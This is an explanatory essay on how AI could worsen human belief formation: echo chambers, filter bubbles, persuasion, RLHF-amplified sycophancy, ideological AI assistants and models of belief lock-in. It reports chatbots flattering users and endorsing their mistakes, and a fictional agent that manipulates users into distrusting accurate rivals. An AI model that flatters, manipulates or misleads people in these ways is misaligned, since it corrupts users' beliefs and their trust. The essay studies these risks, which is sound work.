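# Epistemic Bubbles and AI: Persuasive Low-Quality Content, Filtered Information and the Risk of Locked-In Beliefs

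## Epistemic bubbles, echo chambers and beliefs that sustain themselves

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and how people acquire it. The epistemic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways AI could make people, or whole societies, worse at forming accurate beliefs. The survey *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three main mechanisms: AI systems can persuade and manipulate people, people can rely on AI systems to think for them, and AI output and human belief can shape each other in a loop that narrows what both draw on.

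*The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with advanced AI, describes a future full of AI content that is persuasive but unreliable. People respond by retreating into bubbles that their own AI systems maintain, where they rarely meet an outside view. The essay also describes an opposite future, in which AI tools make false claims easy to catch, and suggests that a society could get stuck in either one. Researchers disagree about how likely the bad future is, partly because some of the terms they use have several meanings.

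### Belief and trust

Almost everyone who believes that antibiotics work or that the climate is warming learned it from other people rather than by checking. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* traces a chain of trust behind belief in climate change. An ordinary believer trusts science journalists, who trust the institutions that certify scientists. The climatologist who analyses an Arctic core sample trusts statisticians, chemists and the programmers who wrote the analysis software. No single person can inspect the whole chain, so "think for yourself" is poor advice if it means trusting nobody.

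People can judge whom to trust, mostly by indirect signs such as a medical licence, a journal's peer review, or whether an engineer's machines work. Agreement is another sign, but it is easy to misread. Nguyen borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with every copy. Nguyen's shorter essay *Escape the echo chamber* adds the case of someone who fills a Facebook group with people who already believe in the Paleo diet. The group's agreement is not evidence for the diet, because its members were chosen for believing in it.

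Chatbots do not fit neatly into this account. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, reports a proposal to treat belief that comes from a chatbot as its own category. It differs from belief based on testimony because no human vouches for the answer, and from belief based on a thermometer reading because the answer comes in ordinary sentences. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for endorsing a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. This is often harmless, as when someone accepts a suggestion about which shop to visit. But chatbots offer few of the usual signs of trustworthiness, and when a thousand people get the same answer from the same model, their agreement may be little better evidence than a single answer.

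### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen's main contribution is to separate epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which most writers had treated as the same thing. A person in an epistemic bubble lacks relevant information or views because their sources omit them, possibly by accident. Bubbles are fragile because exposure to the missing information is enough to correct them. The Blog of the APA's *Breaking ChatGPT to Fix Echo Chambers* (2024) gives the example of someone from Boston who has never left New England, and whose friends all grew up there too. This person concludes that Dunkin' Donuts is the most popular coffee chain in the world, when it is Starbucks. Nothing in the Bostonian's outlook would make them reject the correction, so one look at the figures would probably change their mind.

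An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside sources, so they dismiss contrary evidence when they encounter it. For example, the founder of an online diet group might warn members that food companies pay doctors, and that doctors will attack the diet for that reason. A member who then reads a doctor's full criticism isn't missing any information, but because the founder predicted the criticism, she trusts the founder a little more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption. It explains how exposure to outside views, which is the cure for an epistemic bubble, can make an echo chamber worse.

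One of Nguyen's real cases comes from a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose followers regularly read mainstream news but did not accept it. Another is "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of his forum decided he was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

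People can be trapped in an echo chamber without being stupid. A teenager who grew up in one may seek out new sources and weigh each against what she already believes, as a careful person would, and end up more firmly stuck. Broad distrust is not always a mistake either. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise, who had good reason to think most people around him were corrupt and untrustworthy. Members of an echo chamber go wrong by distrusting outsiders for being outsiders, whatever their record.

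The best known of the three terms is "filter bubble", which the writer and activist Eli Pariser introduced in 2011. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble produced by software that selects what each person sees, such as a search engine that ranks results by the user's past behaviour. Nguyen classes it as one kind of epistemic bubble. Moving to a neighbourhood of like-minded people also produces an epistemic bubble, without software.

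The evidence for filter bubbles is weaker than their fame suggests. AlgoSoc's encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles* (2025) notes that empirical work has questioned both their existence and their impact. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 empirical studies and found that their definitions and measurements differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Several studies found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, and concluded that bubbles and echo chambers were both overblown. Nguyen objects that this finding counts against bubbles but has no bearing on echo chambers, because people can visit a site and still disbelieve what it says.

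### Content that convinces without good grounds, made for one reader

Persuasive low-quality content is text, images or conversation that convinces people without being accurate or well supported. It overlaps with lying but is broader, since a chatbot can confidently give the wrong dose of a drug without anyone intending to mislead. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on chatbots' false statements, observes that fact-checking and similar remedies often assume a communicator with intentions, and so are poorly suited to this kind of error. In honest persuasion, the evidence is what convinces people, as when a doctor persuades a patient to get vaccinated by explaining good trial data. A rough test for low-quality content is whether the message would be just as convincing if there were no evidence for it. By that test, a true claim can still be low-quality.

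The filtering software Pariser described could only choose among things that somebody had already published. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind current chatbots, are trained on text to produce new text. If no article supports a reader's suspicion, an LLM can write one in seconds and then answer the reader's objections to it. Because the article exists for one reader, nobody else comes across it and disputes it.

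In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) uses an extreme thought experiment about a woman whose news, films, office emails and evening companion are all generated for her alone. When a colleague mentions a documentary about Everest at lunch, she doesn't ask whether it was the same one she saw, because hers was made for her. Sarkar quotes Bergstrom and Ogbunu's warning that with articles tailored to each person "we will have no shared understanding of the world", and adds that AI systems translating between people could hide the loss, since conversation would still seem to work. But he doesn't draw the bleakest conclusion. He suggests that an AI tutor that showed people conflicting evidence and addressed their blind spots might make them harder to fool than broadcast television ever did. The difficulty, he thinks, is that the same company may run both the tutor and the entertainment, and that libraries,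 universities and newspapers would have to win the trust of people who had never shared an experience with them.

### Equilibrium and lock-in

Imagine a town of 10,000 households with one accurate newspaper, which needs 4,000 subscriptions to pay its reporters. Above 4,000, it covers the council and the flooded roads well, residents can see that it gets these things right, and subscriptions rise. Below 4,000, it lays off reporters and misses stories, residents conclude that they were right to leave, and subscriptions fall further. The same paper, with the same town and editor, therefore thrives if it starts with 5,000 subscriptions but closes if it starts with 3,000, perhaps because a rumour that the editor takes bribes has driven subscribers away.

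Each ending is an epistemic equilibrium, a stable pattern of beliefs, trust and information sources in which each part keeps the others in place. In the bad one, the paper closed because people distrusted it, and the distrust persists because nobody is left to report that the rumour was false. Epistemic lock-in is a bad equilibrium that contrary evidence can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty. A leaflet clearing the editor would not be enough to reopen the paper, because somebody would have to fund it at a loss for years while trust recovered.

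A chatbot could play the same role as the town's rumour mill. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses "trust lock-in" for the case where many people rely on tools that don't deserve their trust, and those tools keep recommending themselves. Finnveden's *Project ideas* makes the more general point that if the epistemic landscape gets bad enough, people may no longer have the judgment to switch to something better. A town's false beliefs can still be corrected by neighbouring towns or by physical evidence, such as a flooded road. The argument that AI could make errors permanent depends on how well such outside checks would hold up against it.

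### Too much alike or too far apart

Homogenisation means that a whole population's ideas become less varied, while fragmentation means that the population splits into groups that no longer share facts or trusted sources. AI could cause either. Suppose a million people ask one chatbot about a proposed tax. If it gives them all the same case for the tax, their views converge. Their views drift apart, with better arguments on every side, if it instead gives each person a polished version of what they already thought. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement as separate threats. Both could also happen together, with opinion growing uniform inside each group while the groups lose touch with one another.

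Yang and colleagues think there is stronger evidence for homogenisation than for fragmentation. They say feedback between people and AI already drives the first, and they treat the second as a possibility. The harm in homogenisation is easy to miss because each person may be better off. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which generative AI raised the quality or novelty of an individual's work but reduced variety across people. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information and framing problems. Although convergence on the truth would be welcome, people who all reason the same way tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, and fewer of them are in a position to notice.

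### How ratings can teach a chatbot to agree

Whether a chatbot pushes people apart depends partly on sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or validate what the user has said. One source of sycophancy is training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, which gives it fluency and a great deal of information. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and uses its predictions to score answers. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

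If raters like being agreed with, the score will reflect it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 rated pairs of responses from a dataset of the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model describe each pair using 23 features, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

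A modest bias can still grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard idealised result of this training:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward score, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors answers with higher scores. Suppose the original model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that endorsing scores 1 and correcting scores 0. The trained model endorses the mistake about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. If the scores were reversed, the same training would make the model more truthful. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake originally will change very little when $\beta$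 is moderate.

The effect therefore depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher. For each of a set of questions in which the user held a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting answers by score then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often any commercial chatbot endorses errors, which depends on its own ratings and on what its developers do to counteract them. Developers do sometimes have to intervene. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model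 had become excessively flattering. How agreeable answers affect the people who read them has to be tested separately, in experiments.

### Studying a slow process

Lock-in would take years and involve a whole society, so it is hard to study by any method. An argument can show that the steps are consistent with each other, but rarely how strong each step is. To build a mathematical model, an author has to write the steps down as rules and can then work out what follows from them. The newspaper town is a very small model, which shows that the same rules can lead to two different outcomes. We can't learn anything about real towns from it, because the figure of 4,000 is invented.

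Laboratory experiments are much better at establishing cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or do something else, so any later difference in beliefs beyond what chance would produce must come from the conversation. But the conversation may last only ten minutes, and the participant has agreed to pay attention and has no friend nearby to dispute the chatbot's claims. Field experiments randomise people in their ordinary lives for weeks or months, where rival sources and forgetting can erode an effect. Their weakness is that the comparison group lives in the same society. If chatbot use causes a newspaper to close, households that never used the chatbot lose the newspaper too, so the closure creates no difference between the groups. A null result in a field experiment can therefore limit how large AI's effect on individuals might be without ruling out effects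 on the institutions they share.

Observational studies can cover the right scale and length of time, but they have trouble establishing causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which more frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike that sort of effort may use the tools more. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. However, *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that efforts to keep training data clean assume an AI-free human baseline still exists to be sampled, and that this assumption is now in doubt. Studies that try to measure a slow change in belief by comparing people AI has influenced with people it has not rely on the same assumption.

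## The argument that AI could make false beliefs permanent

Nobody has yet watched AI lock a society into false beliefs, so the case for worrying about it rests on an argument about what people would do with more capable systems. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, published an early version. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave a more detailed one that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Both wrote before ChatGPT existed. Barnes's argument goes roughly like this:

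1. Persuasion has weak effects today because nobody can afford to spend hours with each listener.
2. AI companions and assistants will spend those hours.
3. People whose assistant is reliable on things they can check will come to trust it on things they can't, and will let it choose what they read.
4. Ideologies whose followers use these tools to keep members and raise children in the faith will grow at the expense of others.
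5. People will fear manipulation by other groups' AI systems and shut them out.
6. Society ends up divided into isolated groups, or under authoritarian governments that nobody can dislodge.

AI could make false beliefs permanent without having aims of its own. This separates the risk from the more familiar one of alignment failure, in which AI systems do not pursue what their developers intend. Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from alignment failure, and was unsure whether to count it as a separate threat. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion mattered more than alignment. He expected persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve together, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined.

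### Hours of conversation

Barnes starts from evidence that changing people's minds is hard. Political canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Studies have found that propaganda shifted vote share by one or two percentage points, though often with just minutes of television a week.

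Evolution should have made easy ways to manipulate people rare, because someone whom any smooth talker could fool would have done badly among our ancestors. This is a serious objection to the idea that a short video could convert whoever sees it. It has less force against the idea that an AI companion could change its user's beliefs, because wariness of strangers doesn't protect people from those they already trust. Barnes thinks friends and partners probably change people's views far more than campaigns do, but admits that data on this is hard to get. People also tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so a couple's shared politics is poor evidence that either one persuaded the other.

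*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the qualities that make chatbots useful also bypass the mechanisms people use to evaluate what others tell them, though this is still a hypothesis. Fluency may be one such quality. A person who can explain a drug interaction fluently has usually studied it, whereas a chatbot is just as fluent when it is wrong.

Barnes described three systems that would count as successful AI persuasion. Each would have the effect shown in the table on about half of its users.

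| System | Effect on the user | Barnes's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Trusts it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Grows attached over some months, and it sways their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Prefers its advice to friends' advice on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

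Each percentage in the table is the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce such a system at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans. After that point, Barnes expects AI systems that seek power to be the bigger problem. The table doesn't give the chance that society gets stuck, and Barnes called the figures "very made-up numbers".

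At $20 an hour, the $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid listeners, who could then report their opinions. Developers could train a chatbot on those reports, although what people say right after a conversation may differ from what they believe a month later. Barnes also noticed that it is cheap to ask raters whether an explanation convinced them, but finding out whether it was correct takes an expert. This difference in cost also helps make chatbots sycophantic.

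Barnes described three possible worlds five years in the future, which is about now. In the optimistic one, perhaps 5% of people use romantic chatbots, and in the pessimistic one, 30% of young single people regularly use an AI companion. In all three, AI assistants are still obviously worse than a capable human assistant. They have improved faster than that, which makes the next step of the argument more pressing.

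### Trust on questions nobody can check

If an AI assistant is right about train times, tax deadlines and how to fix a dishwasher, its user may trust it just as much when asking whether a war is justified. This isn't foolish, since people treat a good family doctor in much the same way. But the assistant earned that trust on questions where the user would have noticed a mistake, and the user may not notice one in an answer about the war.

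A reader's comment on *AI for epistemics*, a forum version of Forethought's essay, explains why AI could do worse on the other questions. Developers can train AI most effectively where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics, coding and pleasing the user. Such feedback is much scarcer in philosophy, long-range strategy and economics. In Barnes's central scenario, assistants learn from users' reactions to give strong arguments for what the user already thinks and weak versions of the opposing case.

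Misplaced trust does more damage when other beliefs depend on it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* calls a case of belief offloading "local" when it leaves a person's surrounding beliefs mostly unchanged. Accepting a bad restaurant tip is local, but accepting bad advice about which newspapers are honest changes what the person will believe about everything those newspapers report.

Developers can do something about this because, as Finnveden points out, it is much easier to control what information an AI system gets than what a person gets. A developer could withhold everything published after a certain date and ask the system what happened next. If it did well on thousands of such questions, users would have grounds to trust its judgement on questions whose answers it couldn't have looked up. The method works less well for ethics, where no later event settles who was right.

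### Competition between AI systems

In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction set in 2028, Gooen (2025) imagines how people could keep using an AI assistant that misleads them even when a rival offers a more accurate one. Supporters of the MAGA movement use an AI agent called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and hedge funds and some academics use DR-BAYSIAN. DR-BAYSIAN is the most accurate in evaluations, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and DR-MAGA is very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

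People start giving their agents money to bet with. DR-BAYSIAN wins most of the bets at first, but its lead shrinks as the other agents come to agree with it about precise facts in the near future, where a mistake quickly costs money. On everything else, they develop worldviews in which the bets are unimportant or nobody can test the answer. Such an agent might forecast next month's unemployment figure perfectly while teaching its users that the official definition of unemployment is a fraud.

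The agents then compete for people who haven't committed to any of them, since winning over a firm believer is much harder. Eventually most people, especially those with money, are each loyal to a single agent and hand more and more decisions to it. Gooen assumes throughout that developers have broadly solved alignment.

The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it does show a weakness in the claim that markets reward accuracy. They reward it on questions where the answer arrives soon enough for a mistake to cost somebody money, and Barnes's assistant was already reliable on most of those questions. A lot depends on how much easier it is to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. Gooen leaves that open, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) has since tested it in one area. Kokotajlo thought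 it possible but unlikely that the correct side would win once every side had powerful software for making arguments, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect.

Competition could also weaken if a few powerful actors came to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss politics and morality. This is McKenna's main fear in *Sophistry on Steroids?*. McKenna notes research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, and thinks some of the worries about it may be overblown. But a few actors could dominate without superhuman persuasion if most people got their arguments from two or three companies.

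### Ideologies that keep their members

Barnes and Kokotajlo both apply the logic of natural selection to ideologies. A religion or political movement grows when its followers recruit other people and keep their own children in it, and the followers of some movements try much harder to do this than others. At present their efforts often fail. Children drift away, teachers garble the doctrine, and events contradict it. Highly persuasive AI could make these efforts more successful by tutoring every child in the movement for as long as needed and answering any doubts about the doctrine.

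Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Two groups start out equal in size and have equally many children. The strict group keeps 70% of its children, the relaxed group keeps 60%, and those who leave join neither. After five generations the strict group is about twice as large as the relaxed one. If AI tutors raise the strict group's rate to 95% and the relaxed group doesn't use them, the ratio becomes

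$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^5 \approx 10$$

The calculation doesn't depend on whether either group's beliefs are true. Five generations is more than a century, but a movement that also used AI to convert adults could grow much faster.

Kokotajlo expects fewer and more powerful ideologies as a result. Large movements would have more money and data to build persuasion tools, and the tools would improve with use. Central control of the tools would also make it harder for a faction to split off. He concedes that if every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. The selection argument therefore depends on some groups having better tools or being more willing to use them on their own members. Even if the balance stayed the same, members of every group could become harder to reason with.

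Some strange beliefs matter less than others because, as Barnes points out, people often profess absurd things to show loyalty to a group and don't act on them. When groups do act on false beliefs, they suffer the consequences. A movement that rejects medicine loses members to disease, and a government that believes its own propaganda about the harvest runs out of grain. Finnveden worries that AI could weaken this pressure to hold accurate beliefs. Until now, groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if AI systems made all the decisions, the people they served could believe almost anything and stay rich and powerful. Finnveden admits that nobody knows how much this pressure has mattered in the past. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but broader argument that people would lose influence over culture, the economy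 and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in each.

### When refusing to listen is reasonable

Barnes expects people to shut out other groups' AI systems because they fear manipulation, and they could be right to. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a University of Cambridge paper, argues that if persuasive AI-written arguments are everywhere, people lose their warrant for beliefs they form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which happens when a person learns something that removes the support for a belief but does not count against the belief itself.

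If a reader thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and human writers can produce a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, then meeting a convincing argument should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. If an AI system can produce one for 95% of claims, true or false, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%. It is then sensible to ignore such arguments, but the reader will also ignore the sound ones. Members of Nguyen's echo chambers need a leader to teach them to distrust outsiders, whereas here people could learn to distrust outside arguments just by understanding how easily anyone can produce them. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) raised a similar concern, that growing awareness of AI-made content could reduce trust in every source.

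The Cambridge argument has two empirical premises, that within our lifetimes AI will become far more persuasive than any human and that problems in training may leave such systems unreliable about the truth. If developers could build systems that argued well only for true claims, a convincing argument from one of them would be excellent evidence for its conclusion.

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is more optimistic. He discusses an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which chatbots most often used politeness and evidence as their strategies. As he acknowledges, the researchers had told the chatbots to argue respectfully and make a reasoned case, so the result shows that AI can persuade this way, not that it usually will. Readers who can't check the evidence also have to take it on trust.

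Finnveden expects some users to ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and some communities to press their members to do the same. Hostility between political parties gives people a motive. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about 25% of people in the UK and 40% in the US would have been unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. It doesn't follow that they would all let software choose what their child reads.

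Finnveden also thinks that people will more easily agree on a trustworthy AI before they know what it will conclude. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side a careful AI would support, so opponents might agree now to give its findings weight. Once it has contradicted one side, that side has an incentive to deny that it is reliable. A trustworthy AI that arrives late could therefore fail to persuade the people who most need it.

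### Forces that could undo the damage

Forethought discusses several reasons why societies have recovered from bad information before. Keeping a population misinformed takes a lot of work by people who may refuse or change sides. People who discover they can't trust their sources invent new ways to check claims. Outside checks, like the neighbours and the flooded road in the newspaper town, also limit how far beliefs can drift from the truth.

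AI could weaken all of these. Barnes cites an estimate that paid party workers write about 500 million posts on Chinese social media, a job that language models could largely take over. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, set ten years ahead, schools in authoritarian states use AI tutors to instil an ideology, and researchers study pupils' conversations with chatbots to predict who might join a protest. Forethought adds that new ways of checking claims develop at human speed, while AI may change what people see much faster. People who get all their news through one AI system would also hear less from outside. These changes make correction slower and harder, but false beliefs would become permanent only if correction failed.

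Yang and 29 colleagues, several of whom run persuasion experiments, think that persuasion, reliance on AI and feedback loops probably amplify one another. For example, people who have stopped checking claims are easier to persuade, and what they then write online can become training text for the next model, which repeats the claims to others who don't check either. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a shorter loop, in which one AI system reports some news and other AI systems spread the report. Comparing these systems then provides no independent check on the news, as in Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a story.

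How far such a loop spreads a false belief depends on its strength. If every 100 people who believe a false claim lead, through the models, to 50 new believers, those 50 lead to 25, and so on, the total levels off at 200. If every 100 lead to 110, the claim keeps spreading until no one is left to convince. We can't determine which case we are in just from evidence that each mechanism exists.

The historical evidence is mixed. Barnes thinks that most past alarms about declining public reasoning were wrong, including the one about social media and polarisation, and asks for stronger evidence this time. People have long been able to fake photographs, and this hasn't done much harm. Kokotajlo cites suggestions that the printing press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. Those examples support the claim that a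 new medium can do great damage, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the wars ended and most of the regimes fell.

Barnes's central scenario falls well short of complete lock-in. Ten years on, authoritarian states control their populations more effectively, while democracies are more polarised and about 1% of people have given money to an AI-driven cult or regularly chat with its AI. People who accept the same dangers can also disagree about their overall effect. *Beware epistemic collapse* replies to a paper that lists super-persuasion, viral ideologies and stubborn resistance to valid arguments among the effects of superintelligence, but expects the overall effect on society's decisions to be positive. The reply accepts every item on the list but says the paper greatly underestimates the turmoil.

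### Steps that researchers can check

The early steps of the argument are empirical claims that researchers could test. They could randomly assign people to AI companions with different political opinions and measure the participants' views months later, after the conversations have stopped. To test whether trust spreads from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, they could give people assistants that differ only in how well they handle practical tasks, then see whose advice people follow on a disputed policy. Barnes suggested useful comparisons with human influence, such as how much people's beliefs change when they join a new social group, and whether an opinion from an AI persona carries the same social weight as one from a friend.

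Researchers can also observe whether people shut out rival systems. Assistants' settings and usage records could show how many people ask to filter out opposing views, and an experiment could test whether a warning about manipulative AI makes people reject accurate corrections too. The selection argument is harder to test because it concerns how movements grow over decades, though researchers could measure whether groups that adopt AI tutors retain more of their children as members. To study permanence itself, researchers have to rely on the history of how past societies escaped from false beliefs and on mathematical models of how people and AI systems learn from each other.

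## Models of a population and an AI that learn from each other

People led each other astray long before AI, and economists have two standard models of how it happens. In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose diners choose between two restaurants, and each has a private tip that is right two times in three. If the first two diners both pick the worse restaurant, the third should join them even if her own tip favours the other one, because two tips outweigh one. Her choice therefore gives later diners no new information, so they are all in the same position. If diners follow their own tips when the evidence is evenly balanced, the cascade settles on the worse restaurant 20% of the time. A hundred diners who compared tips would almost never choose the worse one. But a cascade is easy to break, because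 everyone can work out that it rests on very little evidence, and one reliable restaurant review could end it.

In the other model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone starts with an opinion expressed as a number and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and other people's opinions. If influence can flow from anyone to anyone else, the group normally ends up agreeing. But the agreed number is weighted towards the starting opinions of the people others listen to most, whether or not they know more. If Ann gives Bob's opinion a weight of 10% each round and Bob gives hers 50%, they settle on an average in which Ann's starting opinion counts for five-sixths. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, describes a common variant by Friedkin and Johnsen in which people always give some weight to their original opinion, so disagreement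 can last.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In both of these models, people have only the evidence they started with. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group that can still get stuck on a wrong answer even though people keep collecting evidence. For example, N − 1 users and one AI might be estimating the length of a bridge. In every round they take new measurements, each with some random error. A user's private belief is the average of her own measurements. Her aggregate belief combines this with what she hears from the AI, and is the only belief she shares.

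Each belief has a precision, which measures how much evidence seems to stand behind it. Twenty measurements have twenty times the precision of one. The model updates aggregate beliefs like this:

$$q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j(t)$$

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{m_i(t+1)\,p_i(t+1) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)\,q_j(t)}{q_i(t+1)}$$

Here $m$ and $p$ are the private estimate and its precision, and $x$ and $q$ are the aggregate estimate and its precision. The trust matrix $w_{ij}$ records how much each participant trusts each of the others. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value, and 0.1 means treating ten of their measurements as one. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, each user's trust in the AI is λ₂, and the users don't talk to each other.

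This would be a sensible way to combine independent sources, but these aren't independent. Suppose a user measures the bridge once and tells the AI, which works her measurement into its own estimate. When the AI reports that estimate, she treats it as fresh evidence and counts her own measurement again. This makes her more confident, and she passes the extra confidence back to the AI. To avoid the mistake, she would have to subtract the part of the AI's answer that came from her. Qiu and colleagues think this happens in practice, because developers train on users' preferences as if AI hadn't influenced them, and users see chatbots as objective third parties.

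Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the users' shared confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence adds less confidence on each trip, and beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, each trip adds more confidence than the last, and beliefs freeze at a false value. With N = 101 and both trust values, λ₁ and λ₂, at 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so the group learns the length of the bridge. With both at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group settles on a wrong length.

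This threshold seems worryingly easy to cross, especially for larger groups. With a million users, trust values just above 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member of a large group less weight, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The AI might do the same. If it gave its hundred users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the group would get stuck only if users took the AI's claims at more than face value. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the AI treats more users as more evidence.

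### How wrong the frozen belief is

Under the theorem, beliefs above the threshold have zero probability of converging to the exact truth. Even a belief with a tiny error counts as false, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether to worry.

The update equations do. Let $S_t$ be the average user's estimate multiplied by its precision, and let $P_t$ be the sum of the measurements she has taken so far, with one measurement as the unit of precision. If only the users measure, and the product is 1.21, then

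$$S_{t+2} = P_{t+2} + 1.21\,S_t$$

Older evidence has made more round trips, and each trip multiplies its weight by 1.21. In the long run, measurements from any round therefore carry about 83% of the weight of those taken two rounds earlier. (The paper's appendix gives weights that fall even faster, but these don't follow from its update equations.) The first ten rounds make up about 61% of the final belief and the first twenty about 85%, even if thousands more follow.

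So the frozen belief is an average of early data and may be quite accurate. If each measurement is typically off by 10 metres, and the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the frozen belief will typically be off by about 20 centimetres. A user measuring alone would need about 2,100 rounds to do as well.

Early errors that everyone shares are much more harmful. Suppose a faulty instrument adds 5 metres to every measurement in the first ten rounds before someone fixes it. Without feedback, the error would shrink to 5 centimetres after a thousand rounds, but with feedback the group permanently overestimates the bridge's length by about 3 metres. A mistaken early news report that everybody read could have a similar effect.

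The "for ever" result assumes that trust never falls. After a thousand rounds, the average of a user's own measurements would be within about 30 centimetres of the truth and would differ from the AI's belief by 3 metres. She would have excellent reason to doubt the AI, but in the model she cannot act on that doubt. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that changes slowly, but only if the product always stays above 1. If both trust values dropped from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, the old belief would make up only half of what users think after about 65 more rounds, and less than 1% after about 110. The model is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop can preserve an error, but only while trust stays high enough.

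### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of equations. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post a view and invite others to argue against it. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, another copy playing an authority read the group's opinions and reported back a single view, and the simulated people then updated their opinions. The opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps, but after 200 rounds they were tightly bunched around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the group ended near one extreme, either 0.1 or 0.9.

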